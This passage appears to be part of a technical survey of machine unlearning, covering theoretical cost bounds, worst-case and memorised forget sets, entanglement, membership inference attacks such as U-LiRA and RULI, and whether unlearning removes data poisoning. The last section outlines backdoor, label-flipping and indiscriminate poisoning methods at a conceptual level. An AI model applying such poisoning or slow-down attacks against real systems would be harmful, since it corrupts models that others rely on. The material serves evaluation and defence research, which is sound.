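| Old mean, ten 3s deleted | 0.3 | 5 |
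| Old mean, ten 300s deleted | 30 | 12 |

In the last row, unlearning takes longer than starting again. For a model with d weights and n training examples, the general bound on unlearning time has the same form:

time ∝ n · d · log(1 + d · Δ / (α · ε))

Here Δ is the squared distance between the best models before and after the deletion, α is the permitted error and ε is the strictness of the forgetting guarantee.

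Allouah and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the in-distribution case, all the training data comes from the same source as the data the model will later be used on, and an adversary may choose which examples to delete. This covers both random forgetting and the worst-case selection of ordinary examples. In the out-of-distribution case, only the retained data has to come from that source, so the forget set can contain anything, such as corrupted records. Because the distinction is about where the data came from, it doesn't correspond to the one between random and class-wise forgetting.

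For in-distribution data, the theory is encouraging. If the size of each example's gradient is bounded, an operator can delete a number of examples proportional to n√α while keeping the error below α. This number doesn't shrink as the model grows. Training with differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one example, and then ignoring deletion requests permits only a number proportional to n√(αε/d), where d is the number of weights. A million weights would therefore reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. Both formulas leave out constants, so they don't show how many images someone could safely delete from CIFAR-10.

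A single out-of-distribution example can make the method take more computation than retraining. One number far enough from the rest can shift a mean by any amount, and Allouah and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one example can do the same to a trained model even when the loss is well behaved. An attacker could exploit this by contributing extreme data and later requesting its deletion, a slow-down attack that Marchant and colleagues described in 2022.

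The proposed defence changes the original training. At each step, and separately for each weight, it discards the f largest and f smallest gradients among the training examples and averages the rest, where f is the number of deletions to prepare for. In the example with ten 300s, the ordinary mean starts 30 away from the target, but leaving out the ten highest and ten lowest numbers reduces that distance to about 0.2 if the other 90 follow a bell curve. With this training, unlearning time no longer depends on how extreme the forget set is. In a test on linear regression with 1,000 synthetic examples, unlearning from an ordinarily trained model could take ten times as long as unlearning from one trained this way.

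An operator has to adopt this defence before any request arrives, whereas the competition's entries had to work with a model that already existed. Discarding extreme gradients may also make the model worse at rare but legitimate examples, which often produce such gradients. Because a neural network's loss has many low points, the theorems don't guarantee anything about the image classifiers in the benchmarks, but they suggest that a fixed amount of unlearning won't be enough when the original model is far from the retrained one.

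The theory also assumes that the unlearning method can train on the retain set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) studies methods that use only the original model and the forget set. For example, suppose a model stores the median of a list. The lists 2, 5, 9 and 0, 5, 6 both have a median of 5. Deleting the 5 changes their medians to 5.5 and 3, the midpoints of the remaining numbers. Someone who knows only the old median and the number to delete can't tell which new median is correct.

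The paper's proof uses many datasets that produce the same original model but need clearly different models after the same deletion. Any forget-only method gives all of these datasets the same distribution of outputs, which can't be close to all the models needed. A forget-only method can avoid this problem if the original model stores more about its training data. For example, anyone who knows the mean and length of a list can calculate the new mean exactly after a known number is removed. The result applies to plain gradient ascent on the forget set, but not to the leading competition entries, which all trained on the retain set.

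### Searching for the worst forget set

*Challenging Forgets* describes a search for the images that are hardest to unlearn. It gives each training example i a variable w_i, equal to 1 if the example is in the forget set and 0 otherwise, and solves two nested problems.

The lower-level problem takes a candidate forget set and produces an unlearned model θ(w), by reducing the loss ℓ on the retain set while increasing it on the forget set:

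θ(w) minimises Σ [(1 − w_i) · ℓ(θ, i) − w_i · ℓ(θ, i)]

The upper-level problem looks for the forget set, of a fixed size, on which this unlearned model still does best:

w minimises Σ w_i · ℓ(θ(w), i) + γ · Σ w_i²

The final term, with a small constant γ, keeps the search stable. The search therefore tends to select examples that the model still classifies well after an attempt to make it fail on them.

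There are too many possible forget sets to test them all, so the researchers let w_i take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusted it gradually. Changing w also changes the unlearned model, and accounting for this would normally take a lot of computation. They avoided this by training the unlearned model using only the sign of each gradient. A tiny change in w almost never flips a sign, so they could ignore its effect on the model. In each round, they trained an unlearned model for 10 passes, then shifted w towards the examples with the lowest loss. About 20 rounds were enough. This shortcut makes the search practical but doesn't guarantee that it finds the worst possible forget set.

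The first test used retrained models. On CIFAR-10, with forget sets of 1% to 20% of the data, these models classified every image in the chosen sets correctly but misclassified 5% to 6% of the images in random sets. A membership inference attack labelled almost none of the chosen images "unseen", compared with about 13% of the random ones.

So even complete retraining doesn't make a model fail on these images. The original model needs almost no change, and methods that change it little do well. The table gives the average gap to retraining over four measures, for forget sets of 10%.

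| Method | Random set | Worst-case set |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| EU-k | 4.04 | 3.28 |
| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 |
| Random Label | 4.38 | 24.88 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 |

CF-k continues training only the last few layers on the retain set. When the forget set was chosen at random, the resulting model still classified 99.98% of it correctly, compared with 94.72% for a retrained model, so CF-k had forgotten almost nothing. This lack of forgetting also gave it the best score on the worst-case set.

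SalUn's gap went from the smallest to one of the largest. Its accuracy on the worst-case set was within a point of the retrained model's, but an attack based on confidence labelled 96% of the images "unseen" for SalUn's model and none for the retrained model. SalUn had made the model's confidence unnaturally low on images that any good classifier gets right easily. A worst-case set like this can reveal when a method does too much, but not when it does nothing.

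The chosen images are largely redundant for training. A network trained without the worst-case set was about as accurate as one trained on subsets picked by specialised selection methods. On CIFAR-100, leaving out the worst-case 5% or 10% of images even improved test accuracy. In a set of celebrity photographs deliberately biased so that blond hair went together with being female, blond women made up a large part of the worst-case set. The model could recognise the removed pictures because many similar ones remained.

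*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) criticises this search for sorting examples into only two groups and for not explaining why some resist forgetting. The paper instead gives each example a continuous difficulty score based on the circuits a model uses to make its decision. The first criticism is weaker than the second, because the values of w between 0 and 1 already rank examples continuously, and the researchers point out that the search can also identify the easiest examples.

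### Memorised examples need the largest change

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, start from the memorisation score. The higher an example's score, the more an unlearning method has to change the model's answer.

They ranked all the training images by this score and formed three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest scores, those with scores nearest 0.5 and those with the highest. When a ResNet-18 was retrained on CIFAR-10 without each set, it correctly classified 99.7%, 73.6% and 23.4% of the removed images, respectively, whereas the original model classified all of them correctly. The table gives the ToW scores, where 1 is ideal.

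| Method, CIFAR-10 | Low memorisation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
| Random Label | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

For the low-memorisation set, leaving the model unchanged worked as well as the best method. SalUn and Random Label did worst because they made the model misclassify images that the retrained model recognised. SalUn reduced accuracy on this set to 81.3%. For the high-memorisation set, making the model misclassify images was an advantage, since the retrained model got most of them wrong too.

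Zhao and colleagues conclude that methods based on false labels, unlike other methods, do better as memorisation rises. Their results for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 don't support this. SalUn fell from 0.964 on the low-memorisation set to 0.538 on the high-memorisation set, and Random Label fell from 0.770 to 0.409. NegGrad+ was the best method on all three sets. Memorised examples are therefore harder for most methods on both datasets, but the best method for them differs between the two. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also reports that the effectiveness of each method it studied varied with the forget set's level of memorisation.

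The researchers tuned each method separately for each forget set, using the retrained model as a guide, so the differences in the table are unlikely to come from settings that suited one set and not another.

The memorisation score measures the effect of removing one example at a time, so in structured and class-wise forgetting it can greatly underestimate the effect of removing the whole forget set. Ordinary pictures of trucks each have a score near zero, but if they are all removed together, the retrained model recognises none of them.

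### How the same images can be both hardest and easiest

The two studies appear to contradict each other. *Challenging Forgets* describes typical images as the hardest to forget, while Zhao and colleagues find that these images need almost no unlearning. The forget sets that Li and colleagues ranked by loss show why the two studies disagree.

One of these sets, the benchmark's "worst case", holds the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on which the original model had the lowest loss, and the other, its "best case", holds the 1,000 with the highest loss. The table shows the share of each set that a model still classified correctly after unlearning, and how far that share was from a retrained model's.

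| Model | Low loss: forget accuracy | Gap to retraining | High loss: forget accuracy | Gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.1% | 0 | 67.3% | 0 |
| Original | 100% | +6.9 | 100% | +32.7 |
| SCRUB | 100% | +6.9 | 99.2% | +31.9 |
| FCS | 99.9% | +6.8 | 90.3% | +23.0 |
| MSG | 78.1% | −15.0 | 61.4% | −5.9 |

The high-loss set is harder when difficulty is measured by distance from retraining, the standard that defines unlearning. FCS ended 23 points from its target on that set and less than seven points away on the low-loss set. The low-loss set is harder when difficulty is measured by remaining accuracy, because FCS made the model fail on only 0.1% of those images, compared with about 10% of the high-loss ones.

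The choice also affects which methods look successful. Li and colleagues call MSG and SSD the best compromises on the low-loss set because they reduced forget accuracy the most among methods that kept a fairly useful model. But MSG's forget accuracy ended 15 points below the retrained model's, and SSD's ended about 27 points below. An unchanged model would have been closer to the retrained model's forget accuracy than either, and would have kept the roughly ten points of test accuracy that both methods lost.

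In the benchmark's high-loss results, the retrained model's forget accuracy of 67.3% implies a score of 32.7% for the attack based on correctness, but the benchmark reports 61.8%. The accuracy is probably right, because adding the reported gaps for SCRUB and FCS to 67.3% gives the forget accuracies implied by their attack scores. If the attack score were right, the retrained model would have classified only 38.2% of the forget set correctly, and SCRUB and FCS would be even further from their target.

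The rule for identifying typical or unusual images makes a large difference too. All the figures below come from CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Rule for choosing the forget set | Source | Retrained model's forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level search | *Challenging Forgets* | 100% |
| Lowest memorisation | Zhao and colleagues | 99.7% |
| Lowest loss | Li and colleagues | 93.1% |
| Highest loss | Li and colleagues | 67.3% |
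| Highest memorisation | Zhao and colleagues | 23.4% |

The training procedures differed, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but final loss seems to track memorisation only roughly. The retrained model's accuracy on the low-loss set was only three points higher than on the benchmark's random set, and its accuracy on the high-loss set was far above the 23.4% for highly memorised images. A network that fits all its training data may end up with a low loss on memorised images as well as typical ones.

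Accuracy can also hide differences between the original and retrained models. On the low-loss set, a confidence-based attack labelled 12.1% of the images "unseen" for the retrained model and none for the original. Leaving the original model unchanged therefore gives nearly, but not exactly, the right result on that set. Attacks on memorised examples can reveal much larger differences.

*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds a similar separation in models that predict numerical properties of materials. A retrained model may have a small error on a deleted record even though the deletion changed the prediction for that record a lot. Suppose two records each have a true value of 10. Retraining without them moves the prediction for the first from 10.1 to 11 and for the second from 11.8 to 12. The retrained model is more accurate on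 the first record, even though deletion changed that prediction more. An experimenter who looked only at the error after retraining would wrongly conclude that deletion affected the second record more.

### Splitting a mixed forget set

A real request will often mix ordinary and memorised examples. RUM was designed for such requests and unlearns one group of similarly memorised examples at a time. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images each of low, medium and high memorisation, and treated the groups not yet unlearned as part of the retain set.

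The experiment compared three ways of applying each method: to all 3,000 images at once, to three random groups in turn, or to the three memorisation groups in turn. The random groups served as a control, since any benefit might have come simply from working in smaller steps.

| Method, CIFAR-10 (ToW) | All at once | Random groups | Memorisation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
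| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

The improvement came from grouping images with similar memorisation scores. Working in smaller steps didn't help by itself, and for fine-tuning and NegGrad+ it did considerable harm. Part of SalUn's gain came from later steps restoring the model's accuracy on the low-memorisation images, which the first step had lowered too far.

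The full version of RUM also chooses a method for each group. On CIFAR-10, it did nothing to the first group, used fine-tuning on the second and SalUn on the third, and scored 0.965. This may not be the best combination, because SCRUB averaged higher than fine-tuning on medium memorisation in the earlier experiment. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best choice for every group, so selecting methods added nothing to its score of 0.921.

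The forget set suited RUM unusually well, as in the later benchmark on vision transformers. A forget set with a continuous range of scores would have less obvious places to split. The experimenters also tuned each step to match the retrained model's accuracy.

*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) objects that memorisation scores take too much computation. Zhao and colleagues had already partly addressed this with the confidence-based estimate that the transformer benchmark later used. Its rank correlation with the memorisation scores was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. The correlations are negative because a model tends to be less confident about the examples it later memorises. Computing the estimate took about 17% of retraining time on CIFAR-10 and 8% on CIFAR-100. This is far less computation than the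 exact scores need, but the competition's organisers had in mind a fifth of retraining time for the whole unlearning process, and on CIFAR-10 the estimate would take up most of that.

### Whether entanglement is a separate cause

Overlap between the forget set and the retain set inside the model, or entanglement, is the other explanation that Zhao and colleagues tested. Their entanglement score compares how widely the features spread within each set with how far apart the two sets lie:

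score = (variance within R + variance within S) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²)

R is the retain set, S is the forget set, μ_R and μ_S are their average features, and μ is the average over all the training data. A high score means the two sets overlap. To vary the score, the researchers ranked images by their distance from μ and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. The most distant images gave the lowest score.

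| CIFAR-10 | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement score | 310 | 1,077 | 1,612 |
| Average memorisation score | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Retrained model's forget accuracy | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.3% |
| ToW, unchanged model | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| ToW, fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| ToW, SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |

Every method did worse as entanglement rose, but memorisation rose as well. The retrained model got about 23% of the high-entanglement set wrong, compared with 5% of the low-entanglement set, so the unlearning methods also had to make a larger change. The experiment can't separate the effects of entanglement and memorisation.

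Memorisation made unlearning harder even where the entanglement score was lower. Of the three sets chosen by memorisation, the high-memorisation set had the lowest entanglement score, about 15,000, but was the hardest for most methods. The low-memorisation set had a score of about 21,000, some 13 times that of the "high" entanglement set, yet an unchanged model came within about 1% of a perfect ToW score on it.

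A random sample also scores high, because its average features are almost the same as those of the whole training set, which makes the denominator tiny. By the formula, a random sample of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images would score roughly 13,000, so all three deliberately entangled sets were less entangled, on this measure, than a random forget set.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, SalUn, which uses false labels, scored low on the high-entanglement set because it forgot too much. It correctly classified only 40.7% of the forget set, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model. Its retain accuracy was almost 100%, which doesn't fit their suggestion that methods using false labels struggle with entangled data because giving a forgotten image the wrong label also affects similar retained images.

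Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, ran a more direct test by changing only the original model and keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six language models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, then tried to remove biology, which made up about 3.7% of the training text.

To control entanglement, they reserved a small part of each network for biology. During some training steps, biology articles could update only that part, and it was switched off for a tenth of the other articles. The six models were trained this way for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Biology became more distinct from the other topics as this share rose, according to three separate measures.

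The researchers then compared the damage to other topics after each method had raised the loss on biology by the same amount. For two of the three methods, the damage was about four times as large in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. For the third, it was about 1.3 times as large, a difference within the margin of error. This is much better evidence that a model's internal structure affects unlearning, because the forget set stayed the same. But the training procedure also concentrates biology in a few weights, which might make biology easier to remove for reasons other than lower entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone.

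In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to predict the damage from each unlearning step before taking it. Their hardness measure, κ, is the dot product of two gradients: g_f, the direction that raises the loss on the forget set fastest, and g_r, the same for the retain set. When κ is large and positive, a step that raises the forget loss also tends to raise the retain loss.

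Suppose an operator requires each step to raise the forget loss by at least a share s of the most that a step of that size could achieve. The paper's condition then depends on the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Some damage to the retain set is unavoidable if

cosine > √(1 − s²)

The threshold is about 0.87 when s = 0.5 and 0.995 when s = 0.1, so a less demanding step can avoid damage even when the two sets are very similar. If the cosine is below −s, fine-tuning on the retain set alone should raise the forget loss by the required amount, at least for one small step.

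Chen and colleagues prove that if the lengths of the two gradients stay the same, the minimum damage never falls as κ rises. They describe earlier measures of difficulty as largely heuristic. But their own condition assumes that the goal is a higher forget loss. For an ordinary image that the retrained model would classify confidently, raising the loss moves the model away from the correct result. Such an image can look very hard by this measure even though it needs no unlearning.

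The first measurement of κ may also be misleading. If the original model had reached an exact minimum of its total training loss, the two gradients would cancel, so they would point in opposite directions for any forget set. Real training stops short of that minimum, but a low κ at the start may reflect how well the model was trained more than how easy the request is. Chen and colleagues note that the conflict can grow over several steps on the same forget set, so an operator would have to recalculate κ throughout unlearning.

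## Attacks on single examples and what averages hide

A random forget set usually contains many images that need almost no unlearning and a few strongly memorised ones that need a lot. An average over the whole set can look safe even when those few images remain vulnerable to attack.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a company to remove one photograph from a model. For 950 of them, the model's output would be about the same whether or not it had trained on the photograph, so an attack can only guess and is right half the time. The other 50 photographs are unusual, and the model memorised them. After unlearning, the attack is still right about these 95% of the time. Its average accuracy is

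(950 × 50% + 50 × 95%) / 1,000 = 52.25%

That is barely better than tossing a coin, so the company could report successful forgetting. But 950 of these people were never at risk, even before the unlearning, and the 50 who were got very little protection.

Privacy researchers often also report the share of forgotten images that an attack detects when it wrongly flags at most 1% of the images the model never saw. Guessing detects 1%. If the attack detects 1% of the ordinary photographs and 60% of the unusual ones, it detects about 4% overall. That is four times the rate of guessing and easier to notice than 52.25% accuracy, but it is far below the 60% rate for the 50 people with unusual photographs.

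### How U-LiRA judges one image

U-LiRA adapts LiRA, an attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022 for ordinary trained models. Others had already tried similar adaptations when Hayes and colleagues used U-LiRA in March 2024 to re-examine several well-known unlearning methods. For a single image, the attack works as follows:

1. Train a model on data that includes the image, then run the unlearning method to remove it. Record the unlearned model's confidence in the correct label.
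2. Train a second model without the image and record its confidence too.
3. Repeat both steps many times with different training data.
4. Rescale each confidence p to log(p / (1 − p)), as the competition did, and fit one bell curve to the unlearned models and another to the models that never saw the image.
5. Query the model under attack, rescale its confidence in the same way to get a value o, and compare the heights of the two curves at o.

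The attack then computes

probability that the model trained on the image = U(o) / (U(o) + N(o))

where U is the curve for the unlearned models and N the curve for the models that never saw the image. It accuses the model if the result is above one half.

For example, suppose that for an unusual picture of a dog, the unlearned models' rescaled values centre on 1.0, a confidence of 73%, and the other models' values centre on −0.5, a confidence of 38%. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model under attack gives a confidence of 70%, o is about 0.85 and the probability is 97%. For an ordinary picture of a dog, both curves might centre on 99% confidence, and the probability would stay near one half whatever the model's confidence.

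### What the stronger attack found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per model. Each forget set held 200 random dog images while the other dog images stayed in the retain set, so this was partial-class forgetting. Half of the 10,240 unlearned models supplied the curves, with 128 models per curve for each image, and the other half served as targets. Sharing the models between images made the experiment feasible.

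Before unlearning, U-LiRA and an average attack were both right more than 78% of the time. SCRUB and L1-Sparse, which fine-tunes a model while pushing its weights towards zero, reduced the average attack's accuracy to below 55%. U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the average attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score 58% to 62%. The average attack did worse despite the advantage of learning its rule from labelled outputs of the model under attack.

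Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs little compute may be good enough for choosing between two methods, even if it understates how much they leak. Average attacks are also still used. In February 2026, *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* reported a comparison with retrained models and also attacked a 10% deletion from CIFAR-10, using one logistic regression for all images.

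U-LiRA's accuracy is also an average, and the results for single images varied widely. Every method made some forgotten images easier to detect than they had been before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues attribute much of this to each method using a single stopping point for the whole forget set. SCRUB, for example, stops when its accuracy on the forget set is close to its accuracy on similar held-out images. At that point, the model still has traces of some forgotten images and does so unnaturally badly on others that they stand out.

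Whether an attack succeeds on a given example also depends partly on chance. In one test, the researchers used SCRUB to produce 100 models with the same image unlearned, varying only the order of the data. U-LiRA detected the image in 90 of them and missed it in ten.

Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for deletion. The U-LiRA attack's confidence increased for over half of the retained images after unlearning with SCRUB or L1-Sparse, and for nearly 70% after NegGrad+. This is probably because these methods train further on the retain set, so the model fits those images even more closely. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also looks at leakage beyond the forget set.

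U-LiRA can lose accuracy when the unlearned models' confidence values form two humps or a long tail, because the bell curves it uses fit those shapes badly. In an artificial two-hump example, the attack was right about 58% of the time, while a version that estimated the shape of the curves from the data was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the figures were 50.1% and 55.6%.

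### Choosing the images most at risk

Even with a strong attack, an evaluation can miss the people most at risk if it picks its targets at random. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (USENIX Security 2025), Naderloui and colleagues address this with a framework called RULI. They first run the ordinary LiRA attack on models trained on half of CIFAR-10. Images that LiRA detects confidently with few false alarms count as vulnerable, and images whose outputs look the same whether or not the model trained on them count as protected. In the main experiment, they put 600 of each into the target set and score the attack only on the vulnerable ones.

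RULI also tests privacy and efficacy separately, while U-LiRA combines them. The privacy test measures whether someone with only the unlearned model can tell a forgotten image from one that was never in the training data. The efficacy test checks whether the unlearned model's output on a forgotten image differs from a retrained model's.

The two answers can differ because unlearning also changes a model's output on images it was never trained on. Suppose a retrained model gives images of unusual dogs 40% confidence, and an unlearning method lowers this to 25% for both the forgotten images and those never used in training. An outsider can't tell the two groups apart, so the method passes the privacy test, but it fails the efficacy test because retraining would have given 40%. RULI therefore builds an extra curve for the privacy test from models that went through unlearning but were never trained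 on the image in question.

The table gives the privacy test's detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false alarm rate, where random guessing would also detect 1%. GA+ is gradient ascent on the forget set followed by fine-tuning on the retain set.

| Method | Random images | Random images of one class | Vulnerable images only | Vulnerable images mixed with protected ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Sparse | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1.9% |
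| SCRUB | 3% | 1% | 5% | 8.5% |
| GA+ | 7% | 3% | 6% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |

For SCRUB and GA+, the vulnerable images were much easier to detect when the method unlearned protected images at the same time. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that the protected images dilute the change needed to forget the vulnerable ones, because each update averages over a batch, but they leave a proper test to future work. This explanation would fit the success of RUM, which unlearns images with similar levels of memorisation together.

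These figures come from a single training and unlearning run. With about 200 unseen images per test, a 1% false alarm rate allows only two false alarms, so small differences mean little. Forget accuracy alone can explain the 21% for NegGrad+, since it was 43.5 points away from the retrained model's. Comparing SCRUB and GA+ is more informative, because their accuracy gaps were almost the same when the forget set mixed vulnerable and protected images, at 7.5 and 7.75 points, but the attack detected nearly three times as many vulnerable images after GA+.

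A further experiment, averaged over ten runs, separated the effect of the attack from the effect of the targets. Against SCRUB, U-LiRA detected 1.1% of random images from one class, and 8.6% when the targets were vulnerable images mixed with protected ones. RULI's attack detected 1.7% of the random targets and 11.8% of the mixed ones. Most of the increase from 1.1% to 11.8% therefore came from the choice of images.

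The pattern also held on Tiny-ImageNet with a pretrained Swin transformer. After unlearning with L1-Sparse, RULI detected 0.8% of random images, slightly less than guessing would. It detected 6.3% of vulnerable images when they were placed among random ones, while an average attack aimed at the same vulnerable images detected 0.8%.

On CIFAR-10, L1-Sparse passed the privacy test even on vulnerable images. However, the efficacy test distinguished its models from retrained ones 81% of the time, and part of its privacy may come from harming the model's performance on unusual images in general. Its accuracy was 94.8% on the whole retain set, which contains the images nobody asked to delete, but only 45.1% on the vulnerable images in that set. On those same vulnerable images, retraining scored 96.2%, NegGrad+ 81.0% and SCRUB 70.1%.

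A reasonable objection to U-LiRA and RULI is that they assume too strong an attacker, one who knows the training and unlearning procedures and can train many similar models. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* separates attacks designed for evaluation, which typically assume a powerful attacker, from attacks meant to expose a real privacy risk, and focuses on attackers who see only a model's outputs. Hayes and colleagues accept that their attacker may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that an evaluation should come as close as possible to the best attack. RULI's rates also describe images selected for their vulnerability, so a typical person who requests deletion would face a much lower risk.

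The other objection is how much computation these attacks need. For 1,200 targets with 30 unlearned models each, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training one model, and U-LiRA about 270 times. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes testing the statistical dependence within a group of forgotten examples instead, which requires no extra training. This could make routine checks practical, but testing a whole group may again hide the few examples that are exposed.

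### How ε varied in the competition

The NeurIPS organisers' estimates of ε for each face show that methods forget some faces less well than others. Triantafillou and colleagues examined twelve methods after the contest, and for several of them ε ranged widely, up to a maximum of about 6. At ε = 6, an attack with equal rates of false positives and false negatives is wrong about once in 400 attempts. Fine-tuning left several faces near that maximum. The eighth-placed entry, which repeatedly resets random layers, left very few above 4.

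Some faces had values near the maximum for all twelve methods, and others were easy for all of them. But difficulty also depended on the method, so a face that one method fails to forget may be manageable for another. PRMQ and the eighth-placed entry had the highest average forgetting quality, yet the faces that were hardest for one were mostly not the hardest for the other.

The organisers decided against scoring each method by its highest ε because they worried this would be too pessimistic, and because it barely distinguished the methods, many of which were about equally bad in their worst case. Their points system separates methods better, but it lets success on easy faces make up for failure on hard ones. Suppose one method gives every face an ε of 1.75, which earns 0.125 points per face under the 2023 formula. Another gives an eighth of the faces an ε near zero, for one point each,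 and the rest an ε near 6, for almost nothing. Both methods average about 0.125 points per face, but an attack is right about 85% of the time on every face with the first, and more than 99% of the time on seven faces out of eight with the second.

### When an attack accuses a retrained model

Looking at single images can also mislead if the attack is weak. Cadet and colleagues tried to find images that resist unlearning by running an average attack on ten CIFAR-100 models per method, each with a different random start but the same forget set. They counted how often the attack correctly labelled each image as a member of the forget set.

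With a ResNet-18, the attack flagged the same 10% of the forget set in all ten runs, even for retrained models, which had never seen any of those images. If the attack had tossed a fair coin for each image, it would have flagged only about 0.1% of them in every run. Yet its overall accuracy on these models was about 49%, no better than guessing.

These results are compatible because the attack applies one rule to every image. If it labels images with low loss "forgotten", it will flag an easy image every time, because any good model has a low loss on it. It will also flag equally easy test images, and these errors keep its overall accuracy near 50%. Detecting an image consistently therefore doesn't show that the model remembers it.

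Cadet and colleagues also found that, for some images, the attack succeeded in all ten runs after 13 of the 18 unlearning methods. They conclude that certain images are difficult for many methods to forget. That may be true, but an image that the attack also flags in every retrained model is not evidence for it. U-LiRA largely avoids this problem because it compares each image only with itself.

### Methods that resisted U-LiRA

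MSG and CT resisted U-LiRA in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues. They trained 64 ResNet models on different samples of CIFAR-10, ran each method on ten random forget sets per model, and retuned the hyperparameters. This is the strongest evidence that competition entries can forget well on other data, because it doesn't rely on accuracy or on an attack that averages over examples.

However, an average over random forget sets could still hide exposed images. SCRUB also looked almost safe from U-LiRA when Naderloui and colleagues chose targets at random from one class, but the detection rate rose more than sevenfold when they chose vulnerable ones. They did not test MSG or CT, so it is still unclear whether those methods protect strongly memorised images.

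*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) presents AMUN, another method with good results, which was developed for random forget sets. For each image in the forget set, AMUN finds a slightly altered copy that the model misclassifies, then fine-tunes the model on those copies. This lowers the model's confidence in the originals while changing little else. After AMUN removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, even strong membership inference attacks did no better than guessing.

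The same thesis gives a reason not to extend such results to whole classes. A model retrained without trucks spreads its probability for a truck image over the remaining classes in a characteristic way. Existing methods for removing a class focus on the probability of that class and do not account for the others. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny built an attack that uses the probabilities of neighbouring classes, and it detected forgotten images that earlier tests had missed.

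## Removing poisoned data, groups and repeated requests

The images in a forget set may have something in common. For example, one attacker may have tampered with all of them, or they may all show people from one demographic group. The NeurIPS competition removed all the images of each chosen person, but most published tests include no forget sets of this kind. Most tests also remove a single forget set from a freshly trained model, whereas a company would have to handle one request after another.

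### Poison that the operator has found in full

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of poisoning on CIFAR-10, using all the tampered images as the forget set. In the label-flipping test, where a picture of a cat might be labeled "dog", FCS did well at removing the false labels. They also single out the noise-injection entry that placed seventh in the competition, but only when the attacker had flipped 2,500 labels, not 5,000.

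In the backdoor test, Li and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of patched test images that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. The retrained model's rate was about 10%, roughly what chance would produce with ten classes. The rate was still about 35% after unlearning with FCS, and it was also high after unlearning with MSG, CT and the noise-injection entry.

The retain set may explain why the competition entries handled the two attacks differently. After label flipping, it still holds thousands of correctly labelled cats, so the repair phase moves the network's prediction for a mislabelled cat back towards the correct label. But no image in the retain set has the backdoor patch, so repair does little to change how the network responds to the patch. The retrained model has no backdoor because it starts from random weights, which never linked the patch to a label.

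In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight published methods against a wider range of attacks. They gave each method all of the poisoned data and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None removed every kind of poison.

One of their attacks is designed to lower the model's accuracy on everything. The attacker picks a bad set of weights, then alters some training images so that the gradients cancel out at those weights and training can settle there. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the longest unlearning runs.

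| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, unchanged | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retrained | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| CF-k | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| EU-k | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |

With 1,250 poisoned images, fine-tuning recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy. CF-k and EU-k, which train only the last few layers, did more harm than the poison. By these figures, SCRUB recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, although the paper says it failed completely against this attack.

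A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one test image. The attacker alters some training images slightly and leaves their labels correct, so an inspector would see nothing wrong. Fine-tuning typically failed to undo this attack, even though test accuracy stayed close to the retrained model's. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of the targeted attack, but when used against the indiscriminate attack, it reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

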